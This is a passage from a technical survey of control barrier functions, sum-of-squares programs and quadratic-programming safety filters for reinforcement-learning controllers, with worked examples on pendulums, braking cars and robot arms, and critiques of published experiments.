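Other methods avoid mixing polynomials and neural networks by making the whole policy a polynomial. Han and Huang (2022), in *Sum-of-Squares Program and Safe Learning On Maximizing the Region of Attraction*, use the same kind of learned model as DDPG-SOSP. They search jointly for a controller and a function that combines a barrier with a Lyapunov function, and they report a much larger region from which the system safely returns to rest. Their SOS program designs the controller itself instead of correcting a separate learner.

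Han and Modares (2020), in *A Satisficing Control Design Framework with Safety and Performance Guarantees*, put SOS programming into policy iteration, a classical scheme that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They work in continuous time with a known polynomial model and minimise a running cost q(x) + uᵀRu. In the evaluation step, an SOS program searches for a polynomial upper bound V on the policy's total future cost. Each new V must lie at or below the last one. If safety conflicts with performance, a relaxation term δ loosens the bound, and the program keeps δ small.

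The improvement step first computes the action that would be best if V were the true cost and safety did not matter:

−½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

A second SOS program then adds the smallest polynomial correction that makes the new policy meet a barrier condition everywhere. This resembles a safety filter that corrects the whole policy in advance.

The scalar system ẋ = x + u with the cost x² + u² illustrates one round. Han and Modares include an allowance for disturbances in the barrier condition, equal to the squared size of gᵀ∇h. With h = 1 − x², the allowance is 4x², and a policy u = −kx meets the condition only if k ≥ 3. If the first policy has k = 3, its total cost from x is 2.5x², ignoring the extra cost term for disturbances, so the improvement step proposes k = 2.5. This gain is too small, so the program adds a correction of −0.5x, which returns the policy to k = 3. The best unconstrained gain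 is 2.41, with a total cost of 2.41x², so safety raises the cost by less than 4%.

Han and Modares's claim that the safe region stays invariant under any disturbance is slightly too strong. Their allowance for disturbances matches the quadratic term that Nanayakkara and colleagues use against sensor errors, and by itself this term guarantees only that the system stays within a slightly larger region.

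The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and it does not learn by trial and error. Every policy it produces after the first has passed the barrier test, so nothing unsafe has to happen during the search.

### A failed proof as a training signal

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, deal with systems whose equations have a known form but unknown parameters. Training a policy first and looking for a barrier afterwards often fails, and the failure does not tell the learner what to change. Their method turns the failure into a number. The program may miss each coefficient of the required SOS identities by up to a slack c, and it looks for the barrier with the smallest c. If the smallest value, c*, is zero, the barrier is valid for the model. Otherwise the learner maximises

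expected return − λ(c*)²

and the weight λ grows during training.

This works because one can differentiate the solution of a semidefinite program with respect to the policy's parameters. In the continuous-time scalar example, with h = 1 − x² and a constant multiplier, the slack is c* = 1 − k for gains k below 1. At k = 0.5 the slack is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to k is −1, so the learner raises the gain even if the reward alone would not lead it to. From k = 1 on, the slack is zero and only the reward affects learning.

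The policy is a polynomial with trainable coefficients, so the certificate covers the exact action the machine takes. For larger systems, Wang, Zhan and colleagues also give a linear program. It writes a positive polynomial as a sum, with nonnegative weights, of products of the polynomials in the inequalities that define the region. This replaces the sum-of-squares program's condition on a matrix's eigenvalues with linear equations.

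They tested both programs on four systems, which needed five certificates in all, two of safety and three of stability. Both programs found all five. The comparison method was a model-based learner with the same parameter identification and, on the safety problems, a limit on the distance to the unsafe region. For its controllers, a search of polynomials up to degree six found only one of the five certificates, a proof of stability. Its controller was unsafe on one of the two safety problems. On the other, the joint method needed a barrier of degree four with the semidefinite program and degree six with the linear one.

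The paper proves that training reaches a point where small changes no longer help, but c* can still be positive there, so success is not guaranteed. A second theorem shows that c* = 0 in the limit if the learner finds the best possible policy at every update, which no gradient method can guarantee.

The finished certificate is also valid only for the parameters the learner has identified. In the experiments these always approached the true values, but Wang, Zhan and colleagues cannot prove that they will. They suggest treating a known bound on the remaining error as a disturbance. During training, a simple rule protects the system by ending a run when the next state might be unsafe for some possible parameter values. The rule checks only one step ahead, so it can act too late.

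## Tuning the parameters of the barrier, the filter and the learner

According to its abstract, *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* uses an SOS program to "tune the learning hyperparameters" of DDPG-SOSP. Hyperparameters are settings a designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. The learner has several, and the barrier and the safety filter add other parameters.

### What each parameter does

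| Parameter | What it sets | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier gain, α or η | How fast the margin h may fall | The filter blocks useful actions far from the boundary | The filter acts late and may need more force than the motors have |
| Uncertainty multiplier, k_δ | How many standard deviations of model error the filter allows for | An error can carry the system out of the region | No permitted action may meet the condition |
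| Slack penalty, K | The cost of violating the barrier condition | The filter accepts violations that the motors could prevent | The solver may run into numerical trouble |
| Learning rate | The size of each policy update | Learning is slow | Learning is unstable |
| Discount factor, γ | How much later rewards count | The policy is short-sighted | The critic's estimates become noisier |

The learner's settings affect the reward but not the filter's safety guarantee. *BarrierFormer* (2026), which trains its own version of *CBF-RL* for comparison, gives typical values: a learning rate of 0.0003, a discount factor of 0.99 and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The barrier condition doesn't determine any of these values. The reward also includes a barrier penalty, with a weight of 10, that applies only when the smallest barrier value is negative. Since the filter is meant to prevent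 negative values, this weight probably has little effect.

The barrier gain α determines how close to the boundary the system gets before the filter first acts. Suppose the braking car approaches the wall at 8 m/s and its policy never brakes. The margin h shrinks at 8 m/s, and the filter acts once αh falls below 8, which happens at a margin of 8/α metres. With gains of 0.5, 1 and 4, this margin is 16, 8 and 2 m. The car needs another 8 m to stop, so it is 24, 16 or 10 m from the wall when the filter first brakes.

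In each case the filter acts 1/α seconds before the margin would run out at the current rate. If the time step Δt is longer than that, the filter can act too late, so αΔt must stay below 1. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), which plans a robot arm's movements in a neural network's compressed version of the state, describes both extremes. With a gain near zero, no step is allowed to reduce the margin, and the planner stalls near obstacles. With αΔt near 1, the planner takes steps so long that its linear approximation fails and the arm collides.

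*CBF-RL* bounds the total effect of treating h as linear by μ/(αΔt). This bound grows as the gain α shrinks, so a small gain is not always the cautious choice.

The effect of a gain also depends on the shape of h. For a system whose velocity equals its command, with the safe region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the current state x = 0.5, the condition with h = 1 − x² allows an outward speed of up to 0.75α. With h = 1 − x⁴, which describes the same region, it allows up to 1.875α. The scale of h also matters. When α is linear, multiplying h by ten leaves the barrier condition unchanged but makes the slack ten times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying a linear slack penalty by ten.

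### The hyperparameter claim of DDPG-SOSP

In the body of the DDPG-SOSP paper, "hyperparameters" means φ, the weights of the network that reproduces earlier corrections. Most researchers would call these parameters. The SOS program influences φ only by supplying training data, just as the QP does in RL-CBF.

The program could not choose real hyperparameters, such as a learning rate or network size, either, because these affect how the policy changes over many episodes and the program's constraints cover only a single step. Huang, Li and Han do not report their learning rates, network sizes or discount factor. Changing k_δ would not alter the action, since the program uses only the GP mean.

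The multiplier L is the closest thing to a tuned parameter. The program sets L before it searches for the action, and L takes the place of a barrier gain in the condition Δh ≥ L·h. But a barrier gain has a minus sign, as in Δh ≥ −ηh, so L can only tighten the condition. If the sign were reversed and L were kept between 0 and 1, the same search would select a barrier gain for every state.

### Choosing the barrier under motor limits

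SOS programming can also choose the parameters of h so that the barrier is valid under motor limits. Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, start from a function h₀ that describes the constraint, such as the distance to a wall, and add multiples of its time derivatives:

h = h₀ + k₁ḣ₀ + k₂ḧ₀ + …

They call −h the safety index. With a single derivative, h is the high-order barrier from the car example up to a constant factor, with α₁ = 1/k₁. The program searches for positive values of k₁, k₂ and so on for which, at every state where h = 0, some permitted action makes h rise. It ignores the interior because their filter acts only at the boundary.

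The search has three steps:

1. Remove the action. The best action sets each motor to one of its two limits, depending on whether more force raises or lowers h. With n motors this gives up to 2ⁿ cases.
2. For each case, describe the bad states, those on the boundary where even the best action does not raise h. A Positivstellensatz identity proves that no such state exists.
3. Restrict most of the multipliers to constants, and replace the condition on the eigenvalues of Q with conditions on determinants. The parameters of h and the multipliers then become the unknowns of one nonlinear program.

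This avoids an alternating search, but because the program is not convex, success depends on the starting guess, which Zhao and colleagues draw at random.

Their worked example is an arm with one joint and a link 1 m long. The tip's horizontal position is cos θ, and it must not pass a wall at 0.5 m. The angle lies between 60° and 120°, and the angular speed and acceleration lie between −1 and 1. The barrier is

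h = 0.5 − cos θ + kθ̇ sin θ

A hand calculation shows that k must exceed about 1.39 for the barrier to be valid. With k = 1, an arm that swings towards the wall at full speed is on the boundary at 114°. Even with full braking, h falls at a rate of 0.41 there, so the barrier is invalid. The arm could still avoid the wall, because it can stop within 29° and the wall is 54° away. A larger k makes the barrier valid by slowing the arm earlier. With k = 1.39, the arm's speed towards the wall at 120° must stay below 0.83 rad/s.

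Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated planar arms with up to 14 joints, using 1,000 random seeds for each:

| Joints | Solver found a solution | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 92.2% | 0.20 s |
| 10 | 91.6% | 0.30 s |
| 14 | 34.7% | 0.42 s |

They then simulated each arm with a policy that always proposed the most dangerous action, and the filter always found a safe one. Repeated attempts can largely make up for the low success rate at 14 joints. Ten attempts take only a few seconds, and if they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 98.6%. For a vehicle avoiding a round obstacle, k has to exceed 1, and the smallest value the solver found was 1.0001, so the method need not be overcautious.

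These tests are easier than controlling a real arm because the controller sets each joint's acceleration directly and the joints do not affect one another. The number of cases therefore grows only in proportion to the number of joints, whereas fourteen coupled joints could require up to 16,384 cases.

### Robustness that the motors can deliver

Protection against disturbances also takes motor power. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, choose the function ε in the condition

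∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ ‖w‖²/ε(h)

where w = gᵀ∇h again shows how strongly each motor raises h. With a constant ε, the right side is the quadratic term that Nanayakkara and colleagues use against sensor errors. A smaller ε gives more protection but can leave no permitted action. Let r be the value of the left side under the best permitted action. If r is positive, the motors can meet the condition exactly when ε(h) ≥ ‖w‖²/r.

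Li and colleagues set ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), which requires less robustness further from the boundary. Taking logarithms makes the requirement linear in ln ε₀ and λ, so a linear program can compute both in advance from sample states.

For the braking car with a gain of 1, r equals h, so no finite ε works when the car is moving at the boundary. Full braking there is just enough to keep h from falling, with no reserve for disturbances. The designer can create a reserve by calculating h with a braking rate of 3 m/s² when the car can brake at 4 m/s².

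In a cruise-control simulation, the car ahead braked from 15 m/s to a stop. A controller with hand-tuned parameters from earlier work exceeded the acceleration limits, but the filter with parameters from the linear program stayed within them. A version that Li and colleagues tuned by trial and error also stayed within the limits but kept a larger gap.

The paper claims that its parameters work throughout the safe set, but its numbers do not support this. The proof requires a sample within 0.1 of every safe state, and the set lies in a box measuring 60 m by 20 m/s by 20 m/s. Covering the set that densely would take millions of samples, and the paper uses 2,000. It also takes 0.2 as the steepest slope of h, although h rises by 1 for every metre of distance.

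### A gain that varies with the state

A single gain may be too strict in one part of the safe region and too loose in another. The gain can change during a run without losing the safety guarantee. If ḣ ≥ −α(t)h, the earlier proof gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ α(s) ds)

The right side is never negative as long as the gain's integral is finite, so the gain may depend on the state, on time or on the output of a neural network. The gain must still stay bounded, and at every moment some permitted action must meet the condition. In discrete time, η must still lie between 0 and 1 at each step.

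Lin and colleagues use this freedom in their modified barrier function, which replaces α(h) with λ(x)h, where λ is a positive SOS polynomial. This suits SOS programming because λ is the same kind of multiplier that restricts a condition to the safe region. The change addresses a weakness of QPs that include a goal constraint, since even an improved version of such a QP guarantees only that the system returns to its goal from states within some unspecified distance of it. Their SOS program chooses λ to make a certified region of successful starting states as large as possible.

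A related program maximises a robustness margin, the smallest value of ∇h·f + λh over the states where the action has no effect on h. Lin and colleagues warn that a large λ makes the filter change fewer actions but also makes the control more aggressive and more sensitive to noise. Neither program includes the motor limits.

Their only numerical test measures the robustness margin on a linear system with two state variables. The margin is 4.9 with α(h) = h, and they report 9.9 with a polynomial λ. The 9.9 cannot be right, because no λ can raise the margin above 7.35. On the boundary λh is zero, and at two boundary states the action has no effect on h, so the margin cannot exceed ∇h·f at those states. This value is 7.35 at both, after correcting an apparent sign error in the printed equations. A constant λ of 1.5 already reaches this limit. One of the published multipliers has coefficients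 in the tens of millions, so numerical error is a likely cause of the 9.9. The example shows that a higher gain helps, but not that the gain needs to vary with the state.

### Learned barrier gains

A learner can also choose the gain. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) puts high-order barrier conditions into a differentiable QP that works with any neural network controller. Gradient descent trains terms that loosen the conditions according to the surroundings. The tests covered merging traffic and robot navigation in two and three dimensions. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) adds a barrier constraint to a controller that plans several steps ahead, and uses RL to learn the function α, in some versions with a neural network. This improved performance in simulations of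 a point mass moving among fixed and moving obstacles.

In *Corridor-based Adaptive Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), a soft actor-critic policy adjusts the barrier gains while the robot drives, but only within an interval that the user sets. If both ends of the interval are positive, the gains stay positive and bounded however badly the policy performs.

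The interval alone does not ensure that a permitted action exists. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), which adapts the gains during operation, defines several barriers as compatible in a state if one permitted action meets all their conditions. A designer can guarantee that a permitted action exists by limiting the networks' outputs, as Kong and colleagues do.

*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) gets more room for the action by letting the gains of a high-order barrier change over time. For the car, let h₁ = pd − v, with an adjustable gain p and a second gain fixed at 1. The barrier condition becomes

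u ≥ (1 + p)v − (p + ṗ)d

With p fixed at 1, the car at 10 m and 8 m/s would again have to brake harder than it can. If p rises at a rate of 0.2, braking at 4 m/s² is enough.

This works only if p has an upper limit. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car can no longer stop, but a fast enough rise in p still satisfies the condition. As the car nears the wall, p has to exceed v/d, which grows without limit. Every action up to the impact meets the condition, but at impact the integral of the gain is infinite, so the guarantee no longer holds. With a cap on p, the program would have had no solution at some earlier point, which would have revealed the problem.

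### Optimising the policy and the filter together

No choice of barrier gain removes the resting points that a filter creates on the boundary. Chen and colleagues keep h fixed and tune three other things together: the gain matrix K of a linear policy u = −Kx, the barrier gain, and a matrix G that weights the filter's corrections. Instead of the plain squared size of the correction, the filter minimises

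(u + Kx)ᵀG(u + Kx)

so G can make corrections in some directions cheaper than in others.

This can help the robot that got stuck behind a round obstacle with the policy u = −(6x₁, x₂). If the sideways gain falls from 6 to below 3, the sticking point at the top of the obstacle becomes a saddle, and nearby paths slide past the obstacle. The same happens with the original policy if the filter penalizes a sideways correction less than half as much as an equally large correction along the line to the goal.

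Chen and colleagues find such values by gradient descent. In each round, they simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting points and compute a loss from the squared distance to the goal, both along the path and at the end. They then differentiate this loss through the filter's closed-form solution and update the parameters.

Throughout training, K must be able to stabilise the system without the filter. Chen and colleagues express this requirement as a matrix inequality, then rewrite it as a set of determinants that must be positive. Each update solves a small optimisation problem that keeps these determinants positive, so the policy remains stabilising even if training stops early. The random starting points make the gradient inaccurate, but this does not endanger stability because the determinants depend only on the parameters and the known linear model.

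In all three tests, the robot moves in a plane and its velocity equals its command:

| Safe region | Resting points before training, apart from the goal | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside a round obstacle | One stable | One unstable |
| A rectangle with five elliptical obstacles | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

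The initial count for the round obstacle is probably incomplete, because the rule that Mestres, Chen and colleagues proved requires two saddles when there is one stable point.

After training, every simulated path stayed in the safe region and reached the goal. This is good evidence for such simple systems but not a proof, because the stability constraints apply to the policy without its filter. They also require a linear system and a linear policy, so the method does not yet cover the neural networks that DDPG or PPO train.

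## Sum-of-squares and quadratic-programming methods compared

*Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* seems to contain the only experiment that uses a QP and an SOS program in the same learning loop. DDPG-SOSP did best on every measure, but the experiment does not show that SOS programming was the reason. The two kinds of program also solve different problems, and engineers who use both usually solve the SOS program once, before the machine runs, and then use a QP to correct each action.

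### The pendulum experiment

Huang, Li and Han used the pendulum task of Cheng and colleagues, with the same limits on angle and torque and the same model errors. They trained three learners: DDPG alone, DDPG with the QP of RL-CBF, and DDPG-SOSP. Each trained for 150 episodes of 200 steps, or about 25 minutes of simulated time. The penalty for each step was θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u², where θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity and u the torque.

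DDPG alone explored without enforcing the limit. The pendulum sometimes went past 1 radian with the QP but never with the SOS program. DDPG-SOSP also had the lowest angular velocities and the lowest accumulated cost. Huang, Li and Han compared 2.5 seconds of motion under an early policy and the final one. With either filter, the pendulum moved more smoothly after training, and DDPG-SOSP steadied it sooner than the QP version did. They add that their method takes more computing time.

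This evidence is thin. The paper plots its results with one curve per learner, so a reader cannot tell how much they would change with another random seed. It doesn't report timings or the number of violations by the QP version. The state has only two variables. Even if DDPG-SOSP's 150 safe episodes were independent, they would be consistent with violations in up to 2% of episodes.

The experiment may also have changed more than the type of program. As printed, the SOS condition is stricter than the QP's, and with h = 1 − θ² it forbids any movement away from upright. The filter then does part of the balancing and lowers the cost before the policy has learned anything. A pendulum that rests at 1 radian for a whole episode has a cost of about 204, compared with about 8 at 0.2 radians. The paper doesn't give the h it used, so this is only a possible explanation. An h that included the velocity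 could also explain the lower angular velocities.

### Why the QP version left the region

In the original experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the QP method never left the safe region on nearly the same task. Several differences could account for this:

- **Motor strength.** Cheng and colleagues' equations describe a uniform rod, and those in *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* describe a weight at the end of a massless rod. In the first version, the motor can stop a pendulum that passes upright at up to 8.7 rad/s before it reaches the limit. In the second, it can do so only up to 4.6 rad/s. Both papers name the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, so the difference may exist only on paper.
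- **The sign of gravity.** Huang, Li and Han's first equation has gravity pulling the pendulum away from upright, and their second has it pulling the pendulum back. If the second equation went into the filter's model, the filter would brake too gently near the limit.
- **The barrier and its gain.** Neither paper gives η, and too large an η can let the pendulum out even if the model is exact.
- **The margin for model error.** Huang, Li and Han don't state whether their QP baseline kept the one from RL-CBF.
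- **Chance.** DDPG explores at random, and some runs push harder against the limit than others.

Any of these could make a QP filter fail, but none is a defect of quadratic programming itself. An unsuitable barrier or a wrong model would also harm an SOS program.

### Quadratic programs and curved barriers

Huang, Li and Han offer a different explanation, which is that SOS programming allows polynomial barriers while RL-CBF uses linear ones, and a larger safe search area should help the learner. But Cheng and colleagues chose linear barriers for RL-CBF and write that their method could support more general functions.

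In continuous time, a QP needs no such restriction, because at a known state the barrier condition is linear in the action for any smooth h, including one computed by a neural network. In the quadrotor simulation of Mestres and colleagues, one QP enforced all 54 barriers, each a curved function equal to a squared distance minus the square of a safe distance. The constraint also stays linear for high-order barriers, for barriers with margins for model error and for filters with slack variables.

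A small example comes from *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026). A cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂ has to stay outside an ellipse in the plane of these two variables, with

h = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1

The motor can apply any acceleration. It cannot affect the rate of change of h where x₁ = 2x₂, but there the drift alone raises h at the rate h + 1. An acceptable action therefore exists at every state outside the ellipse, for every positive barrier gain. In simulation, the filtered paths stayed outside the ellipse for the full 8 seconds, while an unfiltered path entered it. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) uses the same kind of QP around obstacles with inward-curving sides. Its simulated systems could get stuck at these obstacles, but also at convex ones.

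The pendulum task is a poor test of the linear-barrier argument because two linear barriers, 1 − θ and 1 + θ, describe the region from −1 to 1 radian exactly, as does the single curved barrier 1 − θ². When the pendulum starts upright and η = 0.5, the curved barrier lets the next angle reach 0.71 radians, while the linear ones stop it at 0.5. The difference is small near the limit. At 0.9 radians and 1 rad/s, the curved barrier requires a torque of at most −3.7, and the linear ones at most −3.9. Because the pendulum has one motor, the curved condition only sets a minimum and a maximum torque, which a QP can enforce.

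### Curved barriers in discrete time

The argument is stronger for machines with several motors that act in discrete steps, because a nonlinear h then makes the constraint on the action nonlinear. According to *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the constraints for a control-affine system are convex if and only if each h is concave. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that the constraints can be non-convex even when the dynamics are linear.

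If a robot in a plane has next position x + 0.1u and must stay inside a disc of radius 1, then h = 1 − ‖x‖² is concave and the permitted next positions form a disc. The filter can impose this constraint without approximation. The program is no longer a QP, because the constraint is quadratic in u, but it is still convex and quick to solve.

If the robot must stay outside the disc, then h = ‖x‖² − 1 is convex, and the permitted positions surround a hole. The filter can replace h with its linear approximation at the current position, which makes the program a QP again. The approximation never exceeds the true h, so every action the filter accepts is safe, but the filter also rejects some safe actions.

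Linearising does not work as well inside the disc. If the robot moves sideways by 0.35 from (0.95, 0), the linear approximation predicts that the margin stays at 0.098, but the true margin falls to −0.025 and the robot is outside. For a concave h, a linearised filter therefore needs an extra margin to cover the curvature over one step.

Obstacles with corners need another approach. A robot is outside a box if it is beyond at least one of the box's four sides. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) describes such regions by how many eigenvalues of a matrix are nonnegative. For the box, the eigenvalues could be the signed distances to the four sides. At each step, the filter selects the eigenvalues that currently keep the robot in the safe set and constrains only those, which makes the problem convex. An earlier method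 constrained the whole matrix and so rejected more actions. The paper compares the two methods in a simulation of a cart-like system with one flat-sided obstacle and one curved one.

A sum-of-squares (SOS) program is another option, but it has the same difficulty. The block-matrix method makes its search convex again, but only when the safe region is convex.

### One state or every state

A QP filter looks for an acceptable action at the machine's current state, while an SOS program can prove that one exists at every state in the region. The pendulum with h = 1 − θ needed the SOS check, because its QP found acceptable torques at first but later required more torque than the motor could deliver. An SOS check of this h that included the motor's limits would have found no proof, because the condition fails at high speeds.

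DDPG-SOSP solves an SOS program over the whole region, then applies the result to one state. For the pendulum, a QP has two unknowns, the torque and the slack. In the SOS program, with a quadratic h and a cubic approximation of the sine, Δh is a degree-six polynomial in the angle and velocity, and the matrix for one SOS condition has 55 distinct entries. If the algorithm solves both of its stages at every step, one training run requires solving 60,000 SOS programs.

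The extra work of solving the SOS program doesn't produce a better action. If both programs use the same h, gain, model and motor limits, the QP filter never interferes more at a given state than the SOS filter does. The SOS program's actions satisfy the barrier condition at every state, so its action at the current state is one the QP could also choose. The QP picks a different action only if it is closer to the one the policy proposed.

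The two programs also need different models. A QP only needs the values of f and g at the current state, so it can use the pendulum's sine directly, whereas an SOS program needs a polynomial model for the whole region. Huang, Li and Han interpolated the sine from −3 to 3 radians, an interval three times as wide as the safe region. A cubic through four Chebyshev points on that interval has an error of up to 0.03 inside the safe region, compared with 0.001 for one fitted between −1 and 1.

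| | QP as a safety filter | SOS program as a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The action meets the barrier condition at the current state, if any allowed action does | An allowed action exists at every state in the region |
| Model | Control-affine, with f and g of any form | Polynomial, or a polynomial approximation with a bounded error |
| Barrier | Any smooth h in continuous time; in discrete time a linear h, or a curved one with the adjustments above | Polynomial |
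| Work before operation | None, but someone has to supply a valid h | Fractions of a second to many minutes per round of the search |
| Work during operation | Microseconds to milliseconds per step | None, unless the program runs again for new data |
| Conservatism | Depends on h, the gain and the error margins | Can miss valid barriers of higher degree, or stop at a small region |
| Dimension | Cost depends mainly on the numbers of motors and constraints | Cost rises steeply with the number of state variables; 13 is already demanding |

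### Certifying in advance, filtering in operation

To combine the two methods, engineers usually write a polynomial model and run an SOS program to find h, along with a gain for which some allowed action always meets the barrier condition. While the machine runs, a QP uses the stored h to correct each action the policy proposes. The policy can be any neural network, since the SOS proof does not involve it.

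Chun and colleagues work this way, using a QP to enforce the backup set from their SOS program. The polynomials have low degree. For the quadrotor's sideways motion, V has degree four and the controller degree two. The online QP is also approximate. It should impose a constraint at every moment of the predicted backup manoeuvre, but it does so only at a finite number of moments and relies on these being close enough together.

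*Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) divides the work similarly for requirements with deadlines, such as reaching a charging station within a minute. It turns the requirement into a barrier that does not depend on time and enforces it with a QP. For polynomial systems, it proposes using SOS programming to find a valid rate function α in advance.

The filter can use a different gain from the one in the proof. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), the offline program produces a gain λ(x) that varies with the state and is negative in some states, which forces the margin to grow there. Simulations were also run with a fixed gain at least as large as λ(x) everywhere. Every action that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one, so the QP still had a solution, and the looser filter interfered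 less. Both versions stayed safe in simulation. The weak point is that the program estimated the allowance for motion between samples by numerical search and did not prove it.

The SOS program has to run again whenever new data change the learned model, unless the old certificate included an allowance for the change.

### Solve times and region sizes

The published times come from different computers, solvers and problems, so only large differences between them mean anything.

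| Computation | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| QP for an electric motor drive (Wabersich and colleagues) | Each control step | At most 0.028 ms |
| Filter with a constraint quadratic in the action, pendulum (He and colleagues) | Each control step | 1.0 ms |
| Filter with an ordinary learned barrier, same pendulum | Each control step | 2.4 ms |
| Controller that plans seven steps ahead, same pendulum | Each control step | 38.5 ms |
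| SOS search, three state variables (Dai and colleagues) | Each round, in advance | 0.13 s |
| SOS search, quadrotor with 13 state variables (Dai and colleagues) | Each round, in advance | 362 s |

The first figure is from *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025). The filter starts from a convex set that some controller can keep the system inside. It builds the barrier from the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. On the motor drive, the filter had to finish within 0.15 ms and needed less than a fifth of that. It runs an explicit form of the QP, so it doesn't need a general-purpose solver.

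In discrete time, a filter with a neural network as its barrier has to solve a nonconvex problem. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a function Q(x, u) of the state and action that is always convex and at most quadratic in u. The test system is a pendulum that swings between elastic walls, and each run starts close to the edge of the safe region. With an RL policy and no filter, 36.7% of 551 runs were safe. An ordinary learned barrier raised this only to 39.9%, while the quadratic form, trained with a margin for learning errors, reached 100%. An unrestricted network with the same kind of margin can represent more functions, but it took twice as long and reached 92.2%. He and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to the solver, which stopped at poor solutions of the nonconvex problem. Keeping the online problem convex can therefore help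 more than using a more flexible barrier.

The SOS times show why the offline stage matters. Huang, Li and Han's program is smaller than either of Dai and colleagues' programs, so it might finish within the pendulum's 50 ms step, but their paper doesn't report a solve time. For larger systems, better algorithms may reduce the number of rounds. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) handles products of unknowns with a series of convex approximations instead of alternately fixing some unknowns and solving for the others. In a test that computed a barrier, a Lyapunov function and a shared controller for a satellite with limited torque, semidefinite programs took almost all of the time, with 67% spent on the convex subproblems and 31.8% on the search for a suitable step length.

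Papers report solve times more often than the sizes of certified regions. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* plots the share of states that its barriers cover against computation time, which helps an engineer decide when to stop the computation.

A correct safety certificate can still confine a learned controller to a small part of the permitted states. Before any learning, He et al. compute a quadratic barrier from matrix inequalities, a simpler method related to SOS programming. Its region is an ellipse that covers 35% of the permitted rectangle of angles and velocities, or only 11% with the reserve for learning errors. Both percentages are calculated here from values in the paper. Some of the remaining states are unsafe for any controller, but He et al. describe these first barriers as very conservative and enlarge them by looking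 seven steps ahead.

### A fair trial

A fair comparison would separate the choice of barrier from the choice of online program. Three versions of the same learner would do this:

1. a hand-picked linear barrier with a QP;
2. a barrier that an SOS program has certified, with a QP (or its convex quadratic counterpart in discrete time);
3. the same certified barrier, with an SOS program at every step.

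Comparing the first two versions would measure the value of a certified, curved barrier, and comparing the last two would measure the value of solving the SOS program online. The third version should interfere at least as much as the second at any state. *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* compares something like the first version with something like the third, so its result could come from either change.

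Everything else would have to stay the same, including the equations of motion, the starting states, the time step, the motor limits, the gain η, the data for the Gaussian process, the margin for its errors, and DDPG's settings. Each version would need the same random seeds, at least ten or so, because DDPG's results vary a lot between runs. The report should give the number and size of violations, the average correction, the final cost, and the longest time for a single step. The longest time is needed because an average can hide a missed deadline, and even one leaves the machine without a checked action.

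The task should also have a safe region that flat sides approximate poorly. The braking car would work because its true boundary is the curve d = v²/(2a). The pendulum with its speed included would also work. It should be tested with the learned policies and with a policy that pushes at full torque in one direction. The full-torque policy can drive the pendulum out of the safe region when the barrier is the linear h = 1 − θ, but it should never do so when the barrier is certified for the same motor and time step.

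## Larger systems: learned barriers and backup policies

The SOS search for the quadrotor with 13 state variables took about six minutes per round, and each added variable makes the matrices larger. Many machines also have dynamics that low-degree polynomials fit poorly. For such systems, engineers train a neural network as the barrier, prove safety for one finished policy, or use a backup policy that can always bring the machine to a small certified set. All three approaches use learning to find something that SOS programming would otherwise search for, and each needs a separate argument to guarantee safety.

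### Training a network as a barrier

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained two networks together, one as the controller and one as the barrier h. They wanted h to be nonnegative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising wherever it is zero. Each requirement becomes a loss that measures the shortfall at sampled states:

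- max(0, ε₁ − h(x)) at starting states;
- max(0, h(x) + ε₂) at unsafe states;
- max(0, ε₃ − ḣ(x)) at states where h is close to zero.

The small positive numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ make the losses slightly stricter than the conditions themselves. Training lowers the sum of these losses until it reaches zero. It needs only the equations of motion and a list of states, with no simulated runs, because ḣ can be computed from the gradient of the barrier network and the action of the controller network.

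Zhao, Zeng and colleagues use the running example of a car that moves at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. Its state is its distance from the line and its heading error. The controller and barrier networks each have a single hidden layer, with 5 and 10 neurons respectively, and the training states form a grid of 256 by 256 points. The trained controllers usually stayed within the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as how well they settled on the line. The team therefore also tried stricter safety limits, bounded actions and extra loss terms for stability.

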